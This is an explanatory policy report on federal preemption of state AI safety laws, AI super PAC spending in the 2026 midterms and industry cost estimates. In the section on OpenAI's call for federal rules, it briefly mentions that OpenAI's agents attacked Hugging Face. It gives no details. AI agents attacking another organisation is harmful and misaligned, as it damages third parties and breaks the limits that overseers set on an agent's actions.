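Frontier developers face binding rules in California, New York and Illinois, but opponents who lost in those states can still ask Congress to override all three laws at once. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it overrides, which is called express preemption. Courts can also find implied preemption, for example when a company could not obey both the federal and state rules.

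Suppose that 20 states consider safety bills and the industry has a 90% chance of defeating each one. If the outcomes are independent, the industry has only about a 12% chance of defeating all 20 (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). A law in one state can have effects nationwide, because a developer usually sells the same model across the country. A single federal statute could block all 20 bills as well as future ones.

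The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it in May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

But a preemption statute needs Congress to act, so the opportunities to block a bill there protect the state laws. Opponents of SB 1047 needed only the governor's veto to stop it in California, whereas they need many people in Washington to agree to preemption.

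### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to President Trump's main budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, without creating federal rules to replace them.

The sponsors chose the budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. But every provision in such a bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, so Senate Republicans led by Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money.

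The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass the proposed ban on state AI laws. One source of the idea was a "learning period" moratorium proposed in 2024 by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He argued that legislators did not yet know what they were regulating. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, calling it too blunt.

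State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans fought it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out of the bill.

That margin exaggerates the opposition. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version but abandoned it hours before the vote. Once the deal had collapsed, even Cruz voted for removal. Still, the ban's breadth explains much of the result. It threatened child-safety laws, artists' rights and consumer protection all at once, which gave many organised groups a reason to fight it. Olson expected an industry to lose its advantage in that situation.

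Few people had examined the text when the House passed the budget bill by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill but later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no.

### The defence bill and Executive Order 14365

The next attempt surfaced on 17 November 2025, when House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a critical report for the progressive Center for American Progress. Trump backed the effort on social media the next day. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, described Republicans as still circulating the proposed language. They lacked the votes and dropped the plan in early December.

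Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December with the support of David Sacks, a venture investor and then his AI adviser. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws any money left over from BEAD, a federal broadband programme, after they have paid for building networks. Cruz had tried to use the same programme in the Senate.

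A president can sue a state or withhold some grants, but cannot repeal state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out this basic principle of constitutional law four days after the signing. The task force therefore needs a legal theory that a court will accept. It could argue that state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how pigs are housed, even though most of the pork Californians eat comes from outside the state.

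The Federal Trade Commission has offered a different theory, that federal rules would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement setting out this theory. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. No court appears to have ruled on either theory by the end of November.

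Trump's order also called for a legislative proposal. The White House published its framework on 20 March 2026 and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, welcomed it that day, while EPIC called it "light on protection". The framework was not binding, and without a sponsor who could assemble 60 votes in the Senate, it mainly showed companies and states what the president would accept.

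### Pressure without preemption in Utah and Colorado

The administration could still influence a state legislature before Congress or any court had acted. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in the 2026 session. The bill covered developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. These large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, much as in California. If minors were likely to use their chatbots, they would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

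A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, although a later report in the same outlet says Fiefia withdrew it.

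Calling a bill "unfixable" is an effective lobbying tactic because it leaves the sponsor with nothing to negotiate. The claim is also harder to check than an objection to a particular clause. The letter had no legal force, but Utah's Republican senators had good reasons not to quarrel with a Republican White House over a first-term colleague's bill. Fiefia does not seem to have suffered for it. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though primaries depend on many factors and the result is weak evidence about AI.

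Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which was not a frontier safety law, required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to take reasonable care against discrimination. Trump criticised it by name in his order, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

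The lawsuits probably hastened the rewrite, but they don't fully explain it. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original in 2024, and in August 2025, months before Trump's order, legislators postponed its start. Colorado's Democrats wanted to get rid of a law that their governor disliked. In Utah, the bill had met no recorded opposition in committee, so the White House letter is more likely to have been decisive there.

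### The three-year freeze

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They wanted more uniform rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes them as arguing that AI policy would last only "if it's written by both parties". Two more members from each party joined them, including Scott Peters, who had signed the congressional letter against SB 1047.

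The House draft bill would have suspended, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving laws on the use of AI in force. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety plans and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The bill would also have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation a statutory basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

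Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft made no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. The office also acknowledged that the draft would preempt a California law on disclosing training data. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk, so the draft preempted more than its safety provisions required.

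Most of the recorded opposition came from people who wanted stricter rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. ARI was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the industry would use the freeze to challenge other state measures in court.

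They had some grounds for this fear. During training, developers make many of the choices that determine how a chatbot treats children, so a company could have argued that a state rule on chatbots regulates development. Courts would have spent part of the three years deciding which state rules regulated development.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It sorts developers into three tiers.

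| Developer | Test | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Retain a federally licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |

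The licensed assessor would judge whether a developer's plan and safeguards are good enough, whereas Illinois's auditors check only whether the developer follows its plan. Under the bill, the plan and safeguards are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed method for that calculation, so much would depend on the regulations.

The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison. None of the three state laws creates a comparable power.

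In exchange, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The bar has no end date, but states could still protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, decide what their own agencies buy and apply general laws such as fraud laws.

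The word "new" is ambiguous. If it meant only duties that states create after the act passes, SB 53 would survive. But the ban also covers enforcement, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the ban's targets. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because retaliation against employees is not one of the three areas.

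The bill also leaves a gap between the federal duties and the ban on state ones. The duties apply only to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, while the ban protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model. Federal law would not require a safety plan from a developer below the threshold, and states could not require one. DeepSeek-V3 is estimated to have used about a thirtieth of that computation, so its developer would fall in the gap unless it had trained a much larger model. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds by regulation but does not mention lowering them.

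ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* made two further objections. The first was that state rules would lapse immediately while the federal system took years to build. The bill's timetable at least partly supports this. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first licence to hire an assessor. Even if the first licence came out on the day the rules were due, the hiring deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment.

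ARI also feared that courts might apply the ban to patient and consumer safety laws. The clause on incident reporting gives some reason for concern because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophic ones. The maker of a diagnostic model might therefore argue that a state cannot require it to report injuries to patients. The sponsors could fix this by adding a few words.

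### Who backed the bill

Trahan's office soon published *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill from nine organisations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, liked that it applied only to a handful of companies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, thought it was meaningfully better than the June draft but said important issues remained.

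Unusually for a preemption bill, the list includes no AI developers or trade associations. Most of the nine work on AI policy or safety, and some had an institutional interest in what the bill contains. Fathom, for example, promotes independent verification, which the bill would make compulsory for the largest companies. Agreement was incomplete. In the same release, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

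According to a later release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Public Knowledge, a consumer-oriented technology group, supported the bill after the sponsors narrowed its preemption. The change persuaded some critics because it gave up most of what the industry had sought in 2025. Even so, a September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on 23 July.

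### The case against a patchwork

All these proposals relied on the argument that companies cannot sensibly follow 50 different sets of rules. For frontier models, the best case for this argument is that a company trains one model and offers it in every state, so the strictest state effectively sets the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. The worst accidents would also cross state lines, and the federal government has the intelligence agencies and weapons scientists to judge whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Even Fiefia agrees that catastrophic risks are a federal responsibility, according to Keith's (2026) account of a 1 December panel, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

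CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Schruers told the panel that some state online safety rules conflict. One may require a service to verify users' ages while another restricts the personal data it needs to do so. States may also define AI products differently, so a company has to check in each state whether the law applies to it.

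Because these compliance costs are fixed, they fall hardest on small firms, and each new law adds to them. At $50,000 a law, 20 laws would cost a start-up with $2 million in sales half its revenue. Schruers warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. Customers in those states would lose the service whether or not the law made anyone safer.

The argument is much weaker for the frontier laws, which can differ without conflicting. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, but a developer that always reports within 72 hours satisfies both. The start-up in the example would also escape the main duties in all three states, because its revenue is far too low. The FRONTIER Act would override the state laws that companies can most easily comply with, but leave most of the 131 laws in CCIA's count in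 place, because they have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

Fiefia replied that states are "laboratories of democracy", which test ideas that Congress can later copy. Both federal bills borrow from SB 53, which partly supports him. But Justice Louis Brandeis, who made the metaphor famous in 1932, was describing a state that experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". A rule about training a model has effects outside the state that passes it, so the comparison suits Utah's proposed duties for chatbots better than its proposed safety plans for frontier developers.

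Fiefia also told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith presents this as a criticism of the FRONTIER Act, but the three-year freeze was in the June draft. The objection is stronger against the later bill, which would bar state rules until Congress repealed the ban. If federal rules became outdated, states could not fill the gap, and a Congress that took years to pass one AI law might take as long to amend it.

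Butler proposed that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them. Companies would then have a common standard, and courts could deal with real contradictions through ordinary conflict preemption. The proposal would address most of the complaint about inconsistency, but not the complaint that one state can set policy for the rest, because any state could still go further.

So the disagreement is partly about cost and partly about who should decide. People who trust Congress to write a strong law and keep it current have good reasons to prefer a federal ceiling on state rules for catastrophic risks. Others will want states to keep their powers because they expect Congress to pass a weak law and then move on, and the moratorium gave them grounds for suspicion because it offered no federal rules at all.

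### The White House Accord and OpenAI's call

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory federal regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). On 29 September OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord, which is voluntary.

The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These provisions resemble what Illinois requires, but the accord has no penalty for a company that stops cooperating. If a company dismisses its auditor in Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the penalty could reach $1 million for each day without an audit. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing.

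The accord also leaves state laws in force, but opponents of legislation can cite it as evidence that a statute is unnecessary.

OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. It called for binding rules two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when it had an obvious interest in appearing responsible. It had also been arguing for a single national standard since at least 2025. Mandatory national rules could be a strong floor, which would add to OpenAI's duties in Illinois, or a mild ceiling, which would remove them. Outsiders can tell which one a company wants only when it endorses a specific text.

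### A federal floor and a divided government

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, and voters also passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres, so some of that 56% may have cared more about electricity bills than about model safety.

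On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would make the federal standards a minimum states could exceed, rather than a maximum. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, Politico reported. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

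| Proposal | State rules it would displace | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, independent verification, whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, licensed assessors, emergency orders |
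| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only rules less protective than the federal ones | As in July, plus duties on AI that helps build AI |

Trahan had not released the full text by late November, so it was unclear how the floor would work in difficult cases. A state deadline of 48 hours is clearly more protective than the federal deadline of 72. But if a state with that deadline required reports only for incidents that injured someone, its law would be stricter than the federal one on timing and weaker on coverage. Whether it met the floor might depend on whether a court compared the two laws clause by clause or as a whole.

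The floor would satisfy much of ARI's criticism, but it would remove the main thing the July bill offered companies in exchange for audits and emergency orders. Companies would take on new federal duties and still have to meet state ones. Schruers told the December panel that what matters is having "a harmonized national approach", and a floor would provide one only if states chose not to exceed it.

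The Democrats cannot pass the bill alone because they are four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so about 30 House Republicans and at least 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. Trump cannot get a ceiling through a Democratic Congress without offering Democrats something they want. A stalemate leaves the state laws in force, which favors their supporters over the companies.

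More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Democratic and Republican chairs. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. At the December panel, Butler did not expect a federal AI law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident of a comprehensive one.

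States may well act before Congress does. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill, this time as a state senator. Each new law would strengthen the companies' complaint about a patchwork of state rules, but it would also give Congress another model for a federal law.

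## Campaign money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill, a group of AI investors and executives launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. It favours light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. A few months later, supporters of stricter rules founded a rival network, Public First. Both spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections.

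### Leading the Future and the crypto model

The main super PAC passes much of the money it raises to two affiliates, Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. By mid-2026 it had sent each $10 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which has run social media ads urging Congress to pass a national standard in place of state rules. Unlike super PACs, nonprofits of this kind generally do not have to name their donors.

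Very few donors gave most of the known money. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture firm gave $50 million between them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, Gizmodo reported. This is close to what Olson called a privileged group, because a few donors had enough at stake to pay for most of the campaign themselves.

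The network announced in April 2026 that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That figure probably included pledges, because NDTV Profit describes the money as committed, and not all of it arrived. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

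The founders modelled the network on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Andreessen Horowitz is a large donor to both, and the strategist Josh Vlasto works for both. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California (Fortune, 2025). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and giving money to allies and potential allies in both parties.

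Attack spending is cheap if it works, because legislators who are never targeted may still change their behaviour to avoid an attack. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasted in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

### Public First and its allies

Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, runs Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Its central body is a nonprofit, Public First Action, tied to three super PACs: one that works with both parties, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Jobs and Democracy for Democrats. The Texas Tribune (2026) found the two single-party PACs spending in Texas that spring.

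Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and the same amount in July. When it announced the second gift, the company said that both gifts pay for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). This restriction matters less than it seems to, because a nonprofit with $40 million for policy work can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

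By the end of June, Public First Action claimed to have raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given at most a quarter of that by then. Outsiders cannot fully check who gave the rest, or who funds Build American AI on the other side.

Public First Action opposes federal preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards", according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of its first gift to the group. This position is more conditional than Reuters's description of the group as opposed to preemption. The group's priorities also include export controls on AI chips. Anthropic says these policies are not for its own benefit, and transparency rules do expose it to scrutiny, but export controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

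Smaller groups joined the pro-regulation side. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, launched in June to counter Leading the Future. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds You Can Push Back, a super PAC that focuses mainly on AI regulation, so crypto money went to both sides.

### The primary against Alex Bores

New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is safely Democratic, so the party's primary on 23 June 2026 effectively chose its next representative. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Other groups brought the total spent in his support to $19 million.

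Leading the Future opposed Bores because of his AI law, but it had little reason to raise the law with Manhattan Democrats, who mostly want AI regulated. In one advertisement, it attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose customers include the immigration agency ICE. Bores had left Palantir in 2019 and said he did so because of its work for ICE. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, was an early backer of Leading the Future.

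Both networks generally avoided the subject of AI. Their advertisements in the early primaries, including New York's, focused on immigration, Donald Trump and health care, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads*. In Illinois, AP found that the AI and crypto industries paid for television advertisements and fliers that only occasionally referred to those industries. By August, campaigners had collected more than 175 advertisements by AI super PACs from federal and state races, most of which did not discuss AI, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The AI Alliance's advertisements against the RAISE Act had made claims about the bill that readers could compare with its text, whereas attacks on Bores over Palantir gave voters no information about the bill that they could check.

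Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite and took 39% of the vote. Lasher had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. On election night he told the AI companies that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you".

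Bores lost to another advocate of regulation, and it is doubtful that Leading the Future's spending against him decided the race. His outside supporters outspent the group by more than two to one, and he was behind for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What one defeat can deter

The spending may have been meant mainly as a message to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress and so has his own interest in the matter, told Rogelberg that PAC spending is partly a signal. Leading the Future signals that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target, while Public First signals that it will help such a person.

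How frightening this is depends on how many people the network can afford to attack. At $8.1 million each, $140 million would pay for about 17 campaigns like the one against Bores. If 200 legislators sponsored serious AI safety bills, and an attack lowered a sponsor's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, the average sponsor's chance would fall by 17/200 × 15, or about 1.3 points. Few ambitious politicians would notice a drop that small. The most prominent sponsor has much more to fear, because the network would probably attack that person first. State legislative races are also cheaper, so the same money could reach more of the people who have been passing these laws.

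Evidence since June suggests that the attack deterred few of the visible advocates. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after the primary. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed the day after the vote that candidates who favoured AI safety rules were "far from silenced". Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, and its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's spending. Bores told The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", though as the losing candidate he has reason to think so.

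Deterrence is hard to observe, however, because its main effect would be that legislators don't introduce bills. A researcher could look for it by comparing the change in how often legislators sponsored AI bills before and after June 2026 between those who expect a difficult primary and those who don't. Nobody appears to have done this yet, and most of the data will come from the 2027 sessions.

### Greg Brockman's donation

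The campaign against Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, also caused trouble inside OpenAI. The company welcomed the act and later called for mandatory federal rules, and Brockman signed the White House Accord on its behalf. But the network he helped fund opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and it had spent $8.1 million against Bores.

Employees questioned OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, about Leading the Future at a meeting in May, according to an *Inc.* article reproduced by the Center for Political Accountability (2026). The company replied publicly that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity. It also said that it does not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations", and that it had not donated to political candidates or campaigns.

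The reply addresses the charge that OpenAI secretly runs the network, and nobody has published evidence that it does. The reply is less clear about what the company wants, since Brockman is OpenAI's president and can influence its policy as well as his own donations. OpenAI's and the network's positions are also closer than critics suggest. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, says the group wants a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework", and OpenAI also wants a single national standard. If OpenAI wants federal law to limit how strict state rules can be, it and the network agree on what Congress should do. The network's attack on Bores is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's praise for his law.

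In September the Brockmans backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited by Reuters. NDTV Profit links their decision to employees' anger after the Bores race. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. The same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

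### The general election

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 (85%) had won when NDTV Profit reported the results. Two of the other seven races were still undecided, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, so the final number will be between 41 and 43. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 (59%) won. These win rates don't measure either network's influence.

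A super PAC that mostly backs safe candidates can expect a high win rate even if its money has no effect. If it backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 30% chance, it should expect about 42 winners (39.2 + 2.4). Leading the Future's list was somewhat similar, as it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White calls this approach "back the winners", a way to buy or reward loyalty while improving a group's record.

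A national swing to the Democrats decided many of the close races. The network spent the most on supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent over $500,000 each on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, and both lost. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Flint's race and that of Jimmy Gomez, a Californian congressman, were too close to call on 4 November, and Gomez then lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres. Guardrails Alliance had spent more than $1 million each against Flint and Gomez.

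The swing also hurt Public First's Republicans. Its network spent $960,000 supporting Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, which he won, but he lost in November. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel, an architect of the state's original AI law. Evans might well have lost without that spending. State Senator Scott Wiener also won a seat in the House with the network's help.

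White found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, at a cost of $74.7 million. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, owed much of its reputation to Brown's defeat in 2024, when Trump carried Ohio by 11 points. National swings favoured Fairshake's side in 2024 and Brown's in 2026, so neither result shows much about the effect of the spending.

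Published totals for the AI groups differ widely, mostly because they count different things. Leading the Future transferred $20 million to its two affiliates, so adding up the three committees' receipts would count that money twice. Citation Needed's *Crypto and AI PACs* traces such transfers separately from donations. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts donations, including Anthropic's, whether or not the groups had spent the money.

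| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Spending by the two main networks in congressional primaries |
| $79 million | Stan, from White's tracker | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| At least $54 million | NDTV Profit | Leading the Future's spending in the midterms |
| Over $63 million | NDTV Profit | Public First's spending, by its own count |
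| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups |
| $250 million | White | Midterm spending by the crypto and AI industries together |
| $340 million | Citation Needed | Money available to 32 crypto and AI committees, including $70.5 million left from the previous election |

The two networks' own totals add up to at least $117 million, well above the $79 million in White's tracker. The tracker covers only congressional races, while the networks' totals also include spending on state races and probably issue advertising or running costs. Estimates of spending in support of Graham also vary depending on which groups they count. American Mission alone spent over $2 million on her. Adding Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to the network, brings the total to $4.8 million.

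### Whether the money changed anyone's position

Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after his victory.

Other winners hold views that suit their supporters, but they may well have held them before they received the support. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who had nearly $600,000 of support from Think Big, stressed American innovation and competitiveness. Andy Barr, a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky whom the network backed, had told a newspaper in March that he favoured preemption. On the other side, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who already co-chaired the House Democrats' commission on AI, promised to demand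 transparency from AI developers after Public First spent more than $1.6 million on her primary.

So far there is no documented case of a member of Congress changing position on an AI bill because of this spending. The new members do not take office until January, so they have not yet voted in Congress. Members may also worry more about voters than about donors. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, expects members to be "much more frightened" of being on the wrong side of voters than of pro-AI spending.

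Buying access to candidates in safe seats could still be worthwhile. Hunt pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". In September his network had announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in four mostly safe states, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Forty-one senators who already dislike regulation can block a federal safety law without anyone having to persuade them, but forty-one senators can also block the preemption law that Leading the Future wants.

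## Checking cost estimates and evidence

Most legislators lack the staff to work out what an AI law would cost, so they often rely on figures from interested groups. The best-known European figure is the Center for Data Innovation's estimate that the EU AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years. The best-known US figure comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), which claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Neither figure measures what binding rules cost frontier developers.

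The think tank put the cost at €6.2 billion a year, or about €14 for each EU resident. That estimate predates the Act's duties on general-purpose models, so it is no evidence about the cost to OpenAI or Mistral, whether or not it is right about other software. Legislators have also since narrowed and delayed the duties on high-risk systems, so the estimate does not reflect the current law.

### The $600 billion saving

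The trade association released its analysis on 28 November 2025, while Congress was considering adding preemption to the defence bill. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, published his assumptions and a year-by-year table, so anyone could check the result in a spreadsheet the same day. In December, S&P Global (2025) reported the figure as the saving from a ten-year pause on state rules.

The smaller part of the total is $39 billion in cheaper federal contracts. Wagener expects the government to spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He takes a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI from CCIA's own research, and assumes that preemption would raise adoption by 20%:

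0.15 × 0.20 × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion

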